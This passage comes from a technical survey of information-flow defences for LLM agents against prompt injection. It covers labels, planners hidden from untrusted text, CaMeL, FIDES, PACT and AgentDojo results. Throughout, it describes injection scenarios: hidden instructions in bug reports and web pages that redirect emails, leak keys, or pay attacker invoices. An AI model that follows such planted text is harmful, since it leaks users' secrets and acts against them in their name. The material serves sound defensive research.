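A developer can require both policies for a tool, or accept either. Suppose the agent wants to email an outsider. The outcome depends on the rule and on what the agent has read so far:

| Rule for `send_email` | Has read a public web page | Has read a private, trusted file | Has read both |
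| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted action only | Refused | Sent | Refused |
| Permitted flow only | Sent | Refused | Refused |
| Either is enough | Sent | Sent | Refused |
| Both required | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The third rule lets private data go to an outsider only when no untrusted text could have influenced the decision, in which case the user probably meant it. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination in its system for tracking labels through an agent's shell commands. The technical name is *robust declassification*, meaning that the agent may release a secret but an attacker can't make it do so.

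Microsoft's announcement describes an attack of the kind in the last column. An agent sorts bug reports for a software project, and a stranger files a report containing a hidden request to read a file of secret keys and post the contents as a public comment. The report enters with the label (U, L). If the model is fooled and tries to read the file, the loop allows it, but the contents carry the label (T, H), so the conversation's label becomes (U, H). The comment tool accepts only public data, so the loop blocks the call to post the comment.

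In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues used the "either" rule for `send_email` and kept the trusted action rule for calls such as paying money, deleting files and changing passwords. Under the "either" rule, the hijacked email in the running example goes out because the page is public. They report zero successful injections with checks on, but they exclude a few actions of this sort from the count because the policy permits them. They reason that such actions reveal data only to people who could already see it, and that a developer can easily tighten the rule.

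That reasoning holds for secrecy, but an email can do harm without containing a secret. Their rule would allow an email in the user's name that falsely says a supplier has changed its bank details. It refuses messages that contain untrusted links, which removes one common trick. A developer who cares about what is sent in the user's name should require trusted action for email, even though the honest summary will then need her approval.

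The initial label on the user's request also matters. Costa and colleagues treat requests as public by default. If the application instead marks the request as readable only by the user and her manager, the summary inherits that restriction, and even the "either" rule blocks the email to the review desk but allows the one to the manager. This is the best result of any policy so far, but it requires the application to know who the manager is before the agent reads anything.

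### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

Costa and colleagues call the loop's confidentiality guarantee *explicit secrecy*. The term comes from *Explicit Secrecy*, a 2016 paper in which Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues set out to define exactly what taint tracking achieves. The concept rests on Denning's distinction between two ways information can move.

In an *explicit flow*, a program copies data or computes something from it, as in *b* := *a* + 1. In an *implicit flow*, the data determines which instruction runs. Denning's example is

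if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0

Suppose *b* starts at 5. Anyone who reads *b* after the program runs learns whether *a* was zero, although the program never copied *a*. Even when the program skips the assignment, a *b* that is still 5 reveals that *a* was not zero. A tracker that updates labels only when data moves would leave *b*'s label unchanged in that case.

*Non-interference* rules out both kinds of flow. Write *d*₁ =_L *d*₂ when two starting states agree on all public data but may differ in their secrets. A program is non-interfering if its public outputs are the same from both:

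if *d*₁ =_L *d*₂, then output(*d*₁) = output(*d*₂)

Explicit secrecy asks for something different. Take one run of the program and write down everything it did to the data, leaving out the tests that decided which way it went. Call the result *g*. Then apply *g* to any two states that differ only in their secrets. The public parts must come out the same:

if *d*₁ =_L *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂)

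Two small programs from Schoepe and colleagues, slightly simplified here, separate the definitions. The variable *h* is secret.

| Program | Non-interference | Explicit secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| if *h* = 0 then output 1, else output 2 | Fails: the output reveals whether *h* is 0 | Passes: each branch outputs a constant |
| if *h* = 0 then output *h*, else output 0 | Passes: the output is always 0 | Fails: one branch outputs the secret itself |

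So neither property implies the other. Explicit secrecy allows the first program even though it leaks information. Rejecting the second program is a false alarm, which causes some inconvenience.

An agent can leak in the same way. Suppose a user tells her agent to read a confidential memo and, if the merger is going ahead, cancel Friday's staff meeting. The memo and the request are both trusted, so the cancellation passes the trusted-action check. Permitted flow doesn't apply, because cancelling a meeting sends no text from the memo, and Costa and colleagues assign calendar cancellations to trusted action alone. Yet anyone who can see the calendar and knows what the agent was told to do can work out whether the merger is going ahead.

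Non-interference would forbid this, but few users would accept the restrictions. Costa and colleagues conclude that it would mean banning every publicly visible action after any read of secret data. An agent that had looked at the user's private calendar could no longer book a restaurant table, even if the booking contained nothing from the calendar, because the restaurant might infer that the user was free. Most useful tasks involve reading something private and then doing something that other people can see. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data in phone apps, provide only the weaker guarantee for similar reasons.

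A choice between two actions reveals at most one bit, so an honest agent leaks little through its choices alone. An attacker who controls the choices can extract much more, since 128 of them in a row could spell out a 128-bit key. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is riskiest with malicious code, where the attacker decides which flows to use, and a hijacked agent comes close to that case.

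The trusted-action policy closes much of this gap. Once the model has read the attacker's text, it can't make consequential calls, so the attacker is limited to calls the developer thought harmless. The obvious one to use is a web fetch, because the page's owner sees each request. Microsoft therefore suggests allowing tools that read from the open web only when all their arguments are public. Under that rule, the basic loop refuses any fetch whose address the model wrote after reading a secret.

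Refusals can also carry information. Denning pointed out that a program could convey a secret by deliberately triggering violations, if the program's owner could later read the log of refused operations. Likewise, if an agent answers a stranger's questions until it opens a private file and then stops responding, the stranger can guess that it has read something private. Timing and the size of network messages can leak information too, but Costa and colleagues exclude them from their model.

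The formal definition, read literally, also rules out fewer leaks than the loop catches. Costa and colleagues treat the text of a tool call as part of the program, not as data. If the model reads a password and types it into an email, *g* contains the typed text as a constant. That text stays the same whatever password is in storage, so the leak satisfies the definition. The loop still catches it under permitted flow, because the email's body carries the conversation's label. Assurance against leaks through the model therefore comes more from the labelling rule in step 2 than from the theorem.

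### One untrusted read taints the conversation

A join never makes a label less restrictive, and step 1 joins each new message into the history, so the history's label can only rise. A single untrusted page therefore leaves the agent unable to take any trusted action for the rest of the run. Denning described several early systems, including ADEPT, whose labels behaved this way. The drawback of such designs soon became clear, since consulting an unclassified dictionary while writing a secret report makes the dictionary secret too.

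Reader sets shrink just as fast. Suppose an agent reads an email from each of two correspondents, and neither has seen the other's email. The intersection of the two reader sets contains only the user, so the agent may no longer reply to either correspondent under permitted flow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the established term *label explosion* for the end state, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

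The loss is large in practice. Costa and colleagues tested their basic planner on AgentDojo's tasks with and without policy checks, using the older model GPT-4o and no attacks. The checks reduced task completion from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in chat. Completion of travel tasks hardly changed (70% without checks, 73% with them), because many travel tools required only permitted flow, which the tasks never violated.

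Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like this one are unfair to label tracking. They give the unprotected agent full credit for tasks it completes without asking permission, whereas many real products ask the user to approve every consequential action. If the loop asks the user about a suspect call instead of blocking it, label tracking can be judged by how many approvals it saves. By that measure, basic label tracking cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss in completed tasks. This is a better argument for labels than the completion rates are, but it assumes that users read the questions. Kim and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent.

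In Microsoft's version, the only way to lower the label is to drop the untrusted material from the conversation. That suits an agent moving from one bug report to the next. It doesn't help the user who wants her summary, because the agent needs the page to write it, and the summary inherits the page's label. Sending the email before reading the page would pass the check, but the email couldn't include the summary.

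## Planning without reading the untrusted data

The summary has to be in the email, but the planner doesn't have to read it. Ordinary code can store the page under a name such as `$VAR1` and show the planner only the name. The planner can then request "summarise `$VAR1`" and, once the summary is stored as `$VAR2`, "send `$VAR2` to the manager". None of the page's text enters the planner's conversation, so the conversation's label stays trusted.

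### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two language models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the developer should assume that an attacker may take it over at any moment. A third component, the *controller*, is ordinary software that stores the variables, runs the tools and displays results. For the web page summary, the pattern works like this:

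1. The privileged model requests `fetch_page(url)`, with the result to go into `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the page, stores it, and reports only that the step is complete.
3. The privileged model requests `quarantined_llm("Summarise this: $VAR1")`.
4. The controller replaces the name with the page's text, sends the prompt to the quarantined model, and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model requests `send_email(to="manager@company.example", body=$VAR2)`.
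6. The controller replaces `$VAR2` with the summary and sends the email.

The hidden line about the review desk reaches only the quarantined model, in step 4. If that model follows the line, it still can't call `send_email` and can only write text into `$VAR2`. The address in step 5 comes from a model that has never processed the page.

The controller has to keep the summary away from the privileged model too, because a summary can repeat the planted instructions. Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model only chooses from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

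Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake in the controller, such as forwarding the privileged model an error message that quotes part of the page, can undo the protection.

### Hiding only what would raise the label

Hiding every tool result would also hide harmless data that the planner could use. FIDES, the planner from Costa and colleagues, is more selective. It compares the label of each result, ℓ, with the label of the conversation so far, ℓ_σ, and hides the result only if

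ℓ ⋢ ℓ_σ

FIDES hides a result if adding it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. In a trusted, public conversation, it stores a web page labeled (U, L) in a variable but leaves a staff directory labeled (T, L) visible. The rule also applies to the parts of a result, so the planner may see some fields of an email and only variable names for the others.

In a run that Kolluri and colleagues published, a user asked for the link to reset a password. The search returned two emails, with their senders visible to the planner and their bodies hidden. The planner picked the email from `techservices.com` over the one from an `aol.com` address.

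Planners can do a surprising amount without reading untrusted data. One task in Costa and colleagues' tests was to add Alice to the chat channel with the fewest messages. The planner was a simpler relative of FIDES that can pass variables but never read their contents. Because the channel names were untrusted, it received only placeholders for them. It requested the messages from each channel, got an empty list for one, and added Alice to that channel by passing the placeholder for its name.

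Variables also allow different labels within a single call. In the basic tracking loop, every argument takes the conversation's label, because the model wrote all of them after reading everything. In FIDES the model writes only the variable's name. The loop fills in the contents just before the call and keeps their original label, so the email to the manager has these labels:

| Part of the call | Where it came from | Integrity |
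| --- | --- | --- |
| The choice of `send_email` | The planner, which has not seen the page | T |
| `to` | The planner | T |
| `body` | A variable derived from the page | U |

A policy can therefore demand a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted body, which the basic loop could not do.

FIDES gives the planner two tools for working with hidden text. The first, `query_llm`, asks a quarantined model a question about one or more variables and stores the answer in a new variable. The answer's label is the join of the labels on those variables and on the conversation, so a summary of an untrusted page stays untrusted. The second, `inspect`, reveals a variable's contents to the planner and taints the conversation from then on.

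### Tasks that depend on the data

Some tasks need no `inspect` call, because the right sequence of actions is the same whatever the hidden text contains. Costa and colleagues define this property precisely. A task comes with a user's request, a set of tools, and a set *D* of possible starting states of the outside world. Write *S*(*d*) for all the sequences of tool calls, each ending in a final answer, that complete the task from the state *d*. The task is *data independent* if at least one sequence works from every state:

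⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*

Otherwise it is *data dependent*. For this purpose, a call that passes on a variable is the same call whatever the variable holds.

Three plans, lightly adapted from Costa and colleagues, show the difference. Their informal policy is that a call is safe if the model chose it using only trusted inputs.

Suppose a user asks the agent to forward her top three emails to a colleague as a chat message. Two calls are enough:

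1. `read_emails(number=3)` → `#emails`
2. `send_message(to=colleague, message=#emails)`

No model reads the emails. A basic planner would make the same two calls but break the policy, because it would have the emails' text in its conversation when it chose to send the message.

If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails, and the quarantined one does it:

1. `read_emails(number=3)` → `#emails`
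2. `query_llm("Summarise these", #emails)` → `#summary`
3. `send_message(to=colleague, message=#summary)`

This task is still data independent. The summary will vary with the emails, but the three calls will not.

Now suppose the user asks the agent to check the three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. No single sequence suits every mailbox, since some mailboxes contain a request and others don't. The planner has to learn something about the emails:

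1. `read_emails(number=3)` → `#emails`
2. `query_llm("Is there a request for a meeting?", #emails, output=bool)` → `#asked`
3. `inspect(#asked)` → true or false
4. If true, `query_llm("Extract the event details", #emails)` → `#details`
5. `set_event(#details)`

If the answer in step 3 is false, the planner finishes there. If it is true, the strict policy refuses step 5, because the planner chose that step after seeing a value that came from untrusted text. A looser policy could allow the event on the grounds that a single true or false is too small to hold an instruction.

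### How much a yes or no can carry

A value with *k* possibilities carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight actions at most three, while free text has no fixed limit. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can change a "no" to a "yes", but cannot use a yes/no answer to pass on an instruction such as "send this to the review desk".

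Costa and colleagues build this limit into the label. They order output types by how much information each can hold:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

An *enum* is a choice from a fixed list. The full label is then the pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ is the type. A yes/no answer about a public web page has the label ((U, L), bool), and a written summary of the same page has the label ((U, L), string). A policy for `set_event` can accept untrusted bools and refuse untrusted strings.

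The limit holds only if software enforces the type, because the quarantined model, if hijacked, may answer with a paragraph even when told to answer yes or no. *Constrained decoding* enforces the type by preventing the model from generating any token that would break the required format.

Repeated questions weaken the limit, just as repeated choices can leak a whole key, because *n* yes/no answers can carry *n* bits. The label does not record this growth, since the join of bool with bool is still bool. A developer who relies on types therefore needs a separate limit on the number of questions. Having the planner write the questions from trusted information helps, because an attacker can then supply false answers but cannot choose what they mean.

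Even one bit can do harm if an important action depends on it. In a run that Costa and colleagues describe, a user asks about a hotel in Paris and wants a reservation if its rating is higher than 4. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the rating is high enough, receives "true", and books the room. Anyone who can falsify the rating, or plant text in a review that fools the quarantined model, can cause the booking. The attacker can control only whether the agent books the room, but if the user had asked it to pay an invoice that "looks genuine", a single wrong answer could be expensive.

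*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *control flow integrity* from *data flow security*. Control flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the answers that select a branch. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner secures the control flow but not the data flow, so these designs also need policy checks.

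### Writing the whole plan first

FIDES chooses one step at a time, whereas CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, has the privileged model write the entire plan as a program before any tool runs. An interpreter then executes the program, and a quarantined model reads any untrusted text the tools return. According to *SPA*, the privileged model never observes the values that the program produces, so a malicious web page can't change the program. Each value also carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and CaMeL checks these records against a separate policy for each tool. CaMeL calls these records "capabilities", but they work like labels on data, not grants of permission. The policies can express finer rules than a simple order of labels can, but the guarantee depends on people writing every tool's policy correctly.

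A program can contain branches, so CaMeL can handle the meeting request if the privileged model writes a branch for each of the two outcomes in advance. The privileged model can't revise the plan after reading an unexpected result. FIDES allows this by letting the model inspect the variable, but the agent is then no longer allowed to take trusted actions.

How restrictive this is depends on the setting. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four branches. They then adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where the planner has to prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and pages that may already be open. Those programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of the planned steps were fallbacks that did not run. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading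 models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

*SPA* also plans first, but writes its plans in a small language with only six kinds of step, so that a checker can trace every label before anything runs. It tracks branches more strictly than FIDES does, because every step inside a branch takes on the label of the condition that leads to it. In the meeting example, the condition depends on untrusted emails, so creating the event counts as an untrusted action. This catches the implicit flows that ordinary taint tracking misses. If the checker rejects a plan, the planner gets no second attempt, because an attacker might benefit if the planner could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed.

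### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo tests whether a defence stops attacks and whether the agent remains useful. It has 97 user tasks, such as booking a hotel or paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have. The tasks are set in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task from the same environment. They used an attack called Tool Knowledge, in which the attacker knows what tools the agent has and plants instructions to call them in a particular sequence. The benchmark's code then checked whether the user's goal and the attacker's goal had each been achieved.

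AgentDojo has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues wrote wrappers around its tools that label each field of a result, such as the subject and body of an email. They already knew the benchmark's attacks when they chose the integrity labels, which favours the defence. The tested version of FIDES did not use constrained decoding, so the tests don't show how well typed answers work. The results also depend on the policy for actions such as payments, which checked whether the planner's choice of action was trusted but did not check the labels on the arguments.

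These are the numbers of successful injections with GPT-4o, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that they judged harmless or wrongly scored:

| Planner | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variables only, with no way to read them | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Twenty injections succeeded against Tool Filter, a defence that asks the model at the start to discard the tools it won't need. None succeeded against variables alone, so hiding text gives substantial protection even without a policy. FIDES without checks does worse than variables alone because its planner can open the variables.

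AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues report zero because they exclude those cases. Some of the exclusions are plainly right. The benchmark counted one attack as successful when the agent merely requested a Slack invitation, although the policy had blocked the request. Whether other exclusions are justified depends on what one expects of the defence. In one attack, planted text makes the agent tell the user that a certain hotel is gorgeous and well worth a visit. Costa and colleagues exclude it because it changes no tool call and reveals no secret, but the user still gets the attacker's advice.

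The table below gives the share of user tasks that each planner completed when there was no attack. The last row gives the share of tasks that Costa and colleagues classified as data independent, which is roughly the highest score FIDES could achieve under these policies.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no checks, GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
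| Basic, with checks, GPT-4o | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variables only, with checks, GPT-4o | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES, with checks, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Basic, with checks, o1 | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, with checks, o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |
| Data-independent tasks | 95.0% | 90.0% | 56.2% | 57.1% |

Policy checks cut the basic planner's score in banking from 98.8% to 37.5%, and FIDES recovered about a quarter of the loss with GPT-4o. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES outscored the basic planner with checks by 8 percentage points when both used GPT-4o and by 16 when both used o1, an early reasoning model. With o1, FIDES's scores in banking and Slack came close to the share of data-independent tasks. A better model could still score higher in the workspace and travel environments, where many failures came from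 the model confusing variable names and making unnecessary calls.

Some of the successes were luck. In one task, the user asked for the price of a New Year's gift. The planner that couldn't read its variables found a single transaction dated 1 January and reported that amount. In another task, the user wanted a new password if any transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had access to the amounts but not the descriptions. It classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed because no untrusted data had entered the conversation.

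### Results with newer models

GPT-4o and o1 are now old models, but in February 2026 Kolluri and colleagues published results for GPT-5 on the same benchmark with the same policies. They counted the tasks each planner completed without asking for human approval, and those it completed if a person approved every call that needed it.

| Planner, with GPT-5 | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals used in completed tasks |
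| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, asking before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA is a version of FIDES whose tool descriptions include the policy on each tool. It also tracks its conversation's label and must write down why it needs a hidden text before revealing it. The enforcement code is the same as in FIDES, so the gain from 57.1% to 72.7% comes from better planning rather than weaker security.

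A stronger model seems to have mattered less. FIDES averaged about 61% with o1, no lower than with GPT-5. But the two tests aren't strictly comparable, because Costa and colleagues let the planner recover after a refusal, whereas Kolluri and colleagues counted any call that broke the policy as needing approval.

Hiding untrusted text from the planner can make an agent more useful under attack. Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent comments and votes on simulated websites that contain planted instructions. No attack succeeded, and the agent needed no approvals. With o4-mini, it completed 63.9% of the Reddit tasks, compared with 36.1% for a basic agent, which the planted text often confused. But WASP suits this defence unusually well, because none of its tasks requires the planner to read what other people wrote.

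The extra steps make tasks more expensive. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that an average banking task with GPT-4o cost 0.4 cents using the basic planner and label checks, 1.5 cents using FIDES and 3.9 cents using PRUDENTIA. They had not tried to reduce these costs.

### What hiding the text leaves open

The quarantined model still reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can influence the summary. The page about to reach the manager might contain an instruction to leave out the criticism or produce an empty summary, and the tool calls would be the same. The summary keeps its untrusted label, which an email program could display as a warning. Willison pointed out a worse attack, in which the text the assistant shows persuades the user to copy private data and paste it into an attacker's website. Checks on tool calls would not detect this, because the user sends the data herself.

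Hiding the untrusted data also fails when the user wants the agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks require this, such as reading a bill from a file and scheduling the payment it describes. A to-do list is harder because each item may need a different tool. No yes/no question or short menu will cover that, so the planner has to read the list, and every consequential call after that needs approval. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a ten-item list would need ten approvals, but PRUDENTIA can ask the user to vouch for the whole list once.

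An attack can also succeed when the planner makes exactly the right calls. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and a quarantined model extracts the account number into a variable. If an attacker wrote the invoice, the money goes to the attacker, although the planner never read it. The policy in Costa and colleagues' tests would allow the payment because it ignored the labels on arguments. *SPA* instead rejects a call if any argument is less trusted than the tool requires. In tests with the small model GPT-5.4-nano, planning first reduced successful attacks to 0.4%, and adding the label checks reduced them to zero. But the checks cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly by rejecting plans that passed untrusted results to tools that required trusted input. If `send_email` were such a tool, *SPA* would block the email with the honest summary because its body is untrusted,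 even if `to` held the manager's address.

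## Judging each argument separately, and when a label may be lifted

*SPA* blocks that email because it applies one trust requirement to the whole call. The page should shape the body but not the recipient. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, prove that a single verdict on the page's influence can't respect both facts. Their proof compares two calls that match the running example:

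| | Source of `to` | Source of `body` | Right decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest email | User | Web page | Send |
| Hijacked email | Web page | Web page | Refuse |

In both calls, the least trusted argument comes from the web page. A monitor that checks only that argument will therefore block both emails or allow both, depending on whether it permits web content in emails.

Fan and colleagues say FIDES and CaMeL have this weakness. That is only partly fair, because FIDES already labels each argument separately. But a developer using FIDES has to decide tool by tool which arguments need protection. Fan and colleagues' system, PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), gives developers a systematic way to make that decision.

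### Roles, tags and contracts

PACT gives each tool a *contract* that assigns every argument one of six roles. The role determines how trusted the argument's value must be.

| Role | Typical arguments | Default minimum trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Recipients, web addresses, file paths, accounts | `USER` |
| Command | Shell commands, queries that change a database | `USER` or `TRUSTED`, depending on the tool |
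| Credential | Passwords, access keys | `TRUSTED` |
| Content | Message bodies, summaries, reports | `EXTERNAL` allowed |
| Selector | Identifiers and filters that pick out an object | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Flags such as `overwrite` | Set cautiously |

The trust levels run from highest to lowest:

`TRUSTED` > `USER` > `TOOL_OUTPUT` > `EXTERNAL`

`TRUSTED` covers constants set by the agent's own software, and `USER` covers what the user typed. `TOOL_OUTPUT` covers results from structured internal tools. Web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services are all `EXTERNAL`. (Higher means more trusted here, whereas the ordering ⊑ put trusted data at the bottom.)

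Every value *v* carries a provenance tag with three parts:

π(*v*) = ⟨*O*(*v*), τ(*v*), *B*(*v*)⟩

*O* is the set of sources that contributed to the value, τ is its trust level, and *B* is the set of checks it still has to pass. When the agent combines two values, the merge rule gives the result the tag

⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), *B*₁ ∪ *B*₂⟩

This is a join in different notation, extended to cover sources and outstanding checks.

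Just before a call runs, PACT tests each argument against three conditions from the contract:

- τ(*v*) ≥ τ_min. The value is trusted enough for its role.
- *O*(*v*) ∩ *F* = ∅. None of the value's sources is on the argument's list of forbidden sources, *F*.
- *B*(*v*) ∪ *R* ⊆ Discharged. The value has passed all its outstanding checks, plus any that the argument itself requires, *R*.

The list of sources catches mistakes that the trust level misses. Suppose the agent passes the web page through an internal reformatting tool whose contract labels everything it returns as `TOOL_OUTPUT`. The text now has a higher trust level, though nobody has checked it. Its tag still lists the web page as a source, so it can't be used in an argument that forbids web sources. When Fan and colleagues removed this record of earlier steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%.

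Not every tool comes with enough documentation to assign roles, so contracts have four levels of precision:

- **L0** treats the call as a single unit and refuses it unless every argument is `TRUSTED`.
- **L1** sets one threshold for all of a tool's arguments.
- **L2** sets a separate requirement for each argument, according to its role.
- **L3** adds named procedures that may excuse a failed check.

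With perfect labels, PACT blocked every attack at all four levels. The share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 8.3% at L0 to 58.3% at L1 and 100% at L2 and L3. A developer can therefore start with a crude contract and refine it later, though PACT will wrongly refuse some legitimate tasks in the meantime.

### The check on the honest and the hijacked email

Suppose the user typed her manager's address into the request, and `send_email` has an L2 contract. The `to` argument is a target, which requires at least `USER` and forbids web pages as a source. The `body` argument is content and accepts anything. Neither argument requires further checks.

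| | `to`, honest | `to`, hijacked | `body`, in both emails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | User | Web page | User and web page |
| Trust level | `USER` | `EXTERNAL` | `EXTERNAL` |
| Trusted enough? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Free of forbidden sources? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outstanding checks done? | Yes, there are none | Yes, there are none | Yes, there are none |

The algorithm checks the arguments in order and records the conditions that each one fails. For the honest email it finds no failures, so it runs the call and tags the result. For the hijacked email it finds two failures at `to` and blocks the call without checking the body. Under an L3 contract, the algorithm would also search for an approved procedure that could establish that the address is trustworthy, but a sensible contract would not list one for an address found in white text on a stranger's page.

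If the user typed only "my manager", the agent has to look up the address in the staff directory. Directory results are `TOOL_OUTPUT`, one level below what `to` requires, so PACT would refuse a legitimate email. The developer could lower the requirement to `TOOL_OUTPUT` and keep web pages on the forbidden list, or write an L3 procedure that approves addresses from the directory.

### Perfect labels and inferred ones

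Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 scenarios that they had labeled correctly by hand. It allowed all nine legitimate calls and blocked all eight attacks. Their version of CaMeL's rule blocked every attack but also six legitimate calls, while their version of FIDES's rule blocked three legitimate calls and missed five attacks. They wrote the scenarios to test the distinction that PACT draws, and they reimplemented only the other systems' enforcement rules. The perfect score therefore shows that PACT's rule works when its inputs are correct, but it is little evidence of how well PACT would protect a working agent.

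On AgentDojo, PACT had to infer the labels itself. PACT and CaMeL both blocked all 27 injections on each of the three models that Fan and colleagues call the strongest.

| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL | Utility, PACT | Injections blocked, no defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% |

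The utility results are more informative than the security results. On a set of 97 tasks, PACT's completion rate was 8 to 16 percentage points higher than CaMeL's. The security result is weaker evidence than "100%" suggests, because it rests on only 27 cases, and one failure would lower it to 96.3%. On two of these models, only one injection succeeded without any defence, so PACT had only one attack to stop. For two further models, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in the text and 100% in the results table.

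Inference is necessary because PACT lets the planner read the page. The planner then types out the arguments itself, and nothing in the text of an address records where the planner got it. PACT reconstructs the origin as follows:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user typed, or a trusted constant, it gets that source's tag.
2. If it exactly matches part of an earlier tool result, it gets that result's tag.
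3. If it is recognisably a transformation of known values, it gets their merged tags.
4. If the origin is still unclear and the argument's role carries authority, the value gets a low trust level.
5. Otherwise a language model guesses, and PACT assigns low trust if the guess is uncertain.

PACT also drafts the contracts automatically from the names and descriptions of each tool's arguments. On 20 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software, it assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of provenance labels correctly.

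The danger depends on the kind of error. If PACT mistakes a message body for a target, the user loses a legitimate email, but if it mistakes a target for content, an attacker can choose the recipient. Fan and colleagues tested this by corrupting the roles. PACT blocked 88% of attacks when half the roles were wrong at random and some general back-up policies were switched on. It blocked only 40% when every target was labelled as content. Errors in a real deployment are likely to be closer to the second test. An argument called `query` might hold search text in one tool and a database command in another. If PACT mislabels the argument in one tool, it does so on every call, and an attacker needs to find only one such tool. The mistake that none of PACT's other checks caught was trusting a tool's output too much.

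I would not conclude from these figures that argument-level checks are impractical, only that full automation of the labels is premature.

 

In a seven-day trial with 15 tools, Fan and colleagues spent a total of 75 minutes setting up the contracts. PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. The trial was small, but it suggests that it is practical for a developer to check the contracts for the tools that send, pay or delete.

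Provenance is harder to check by hand, because it changes with every call. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead requires the agent to state a source for each argument in the tool call. That avoids guesswork, but the model reporting the sources is the one the attacker is trying to deceive. FIDES's variables are more reliable, because ordinary code keeps the label on their contents.

Exact matching can also attribute a value to the user when the page caused the model to choose it, and better accuracy wouldn't fix this. Suppose the user writes, "Email the summary to ana@company.example. I'll tell li@client.example about it myself." The page's hidden line says to send the summary to the client. If the model obeys, the address in `to` exactly matches one the user typed, so PACT tags it `USER` and the email goes out. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) therefore requires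 a record of everything that may have influenced a value or the decision to use it.

PACT also doesn't check whether the call should happen at all. A page could get the agent to run a destructive tool whose arguments are all trusted constants, and every argument would pass. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine provenance for each argument with a check that the user's request authorises the call's effects. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, and it reduced utility by at most three percentage points. But the version they tested can restore a call that the provenance check has blocked. Their formal guarantee covers a stricter version, for which they report no such results.

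### Why some labels have to be lifted

Some legitimate tasks require an untrusted value in a sensitive argument. In an example from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the file's identifier only from the search results, which might also contain an instruction to send a second copy to an attacker. Using the identifier completes the task the user authorised, but sending the second copy would extend the agent's authority beyond that task. A rule that bars all search results from sensitive arguments would block both actions.

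The solution is a *release*, which lifts a label deliberately and according to rules. Lifting an integrity label is called *endorsement*, and lifting a confidentiality label is called *declassification*. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, classify releases by what information the system releases, who releases it, where and when. For the quarterly report, a sensible rule would let trusted code release one file identifier into the attachment field during this task.

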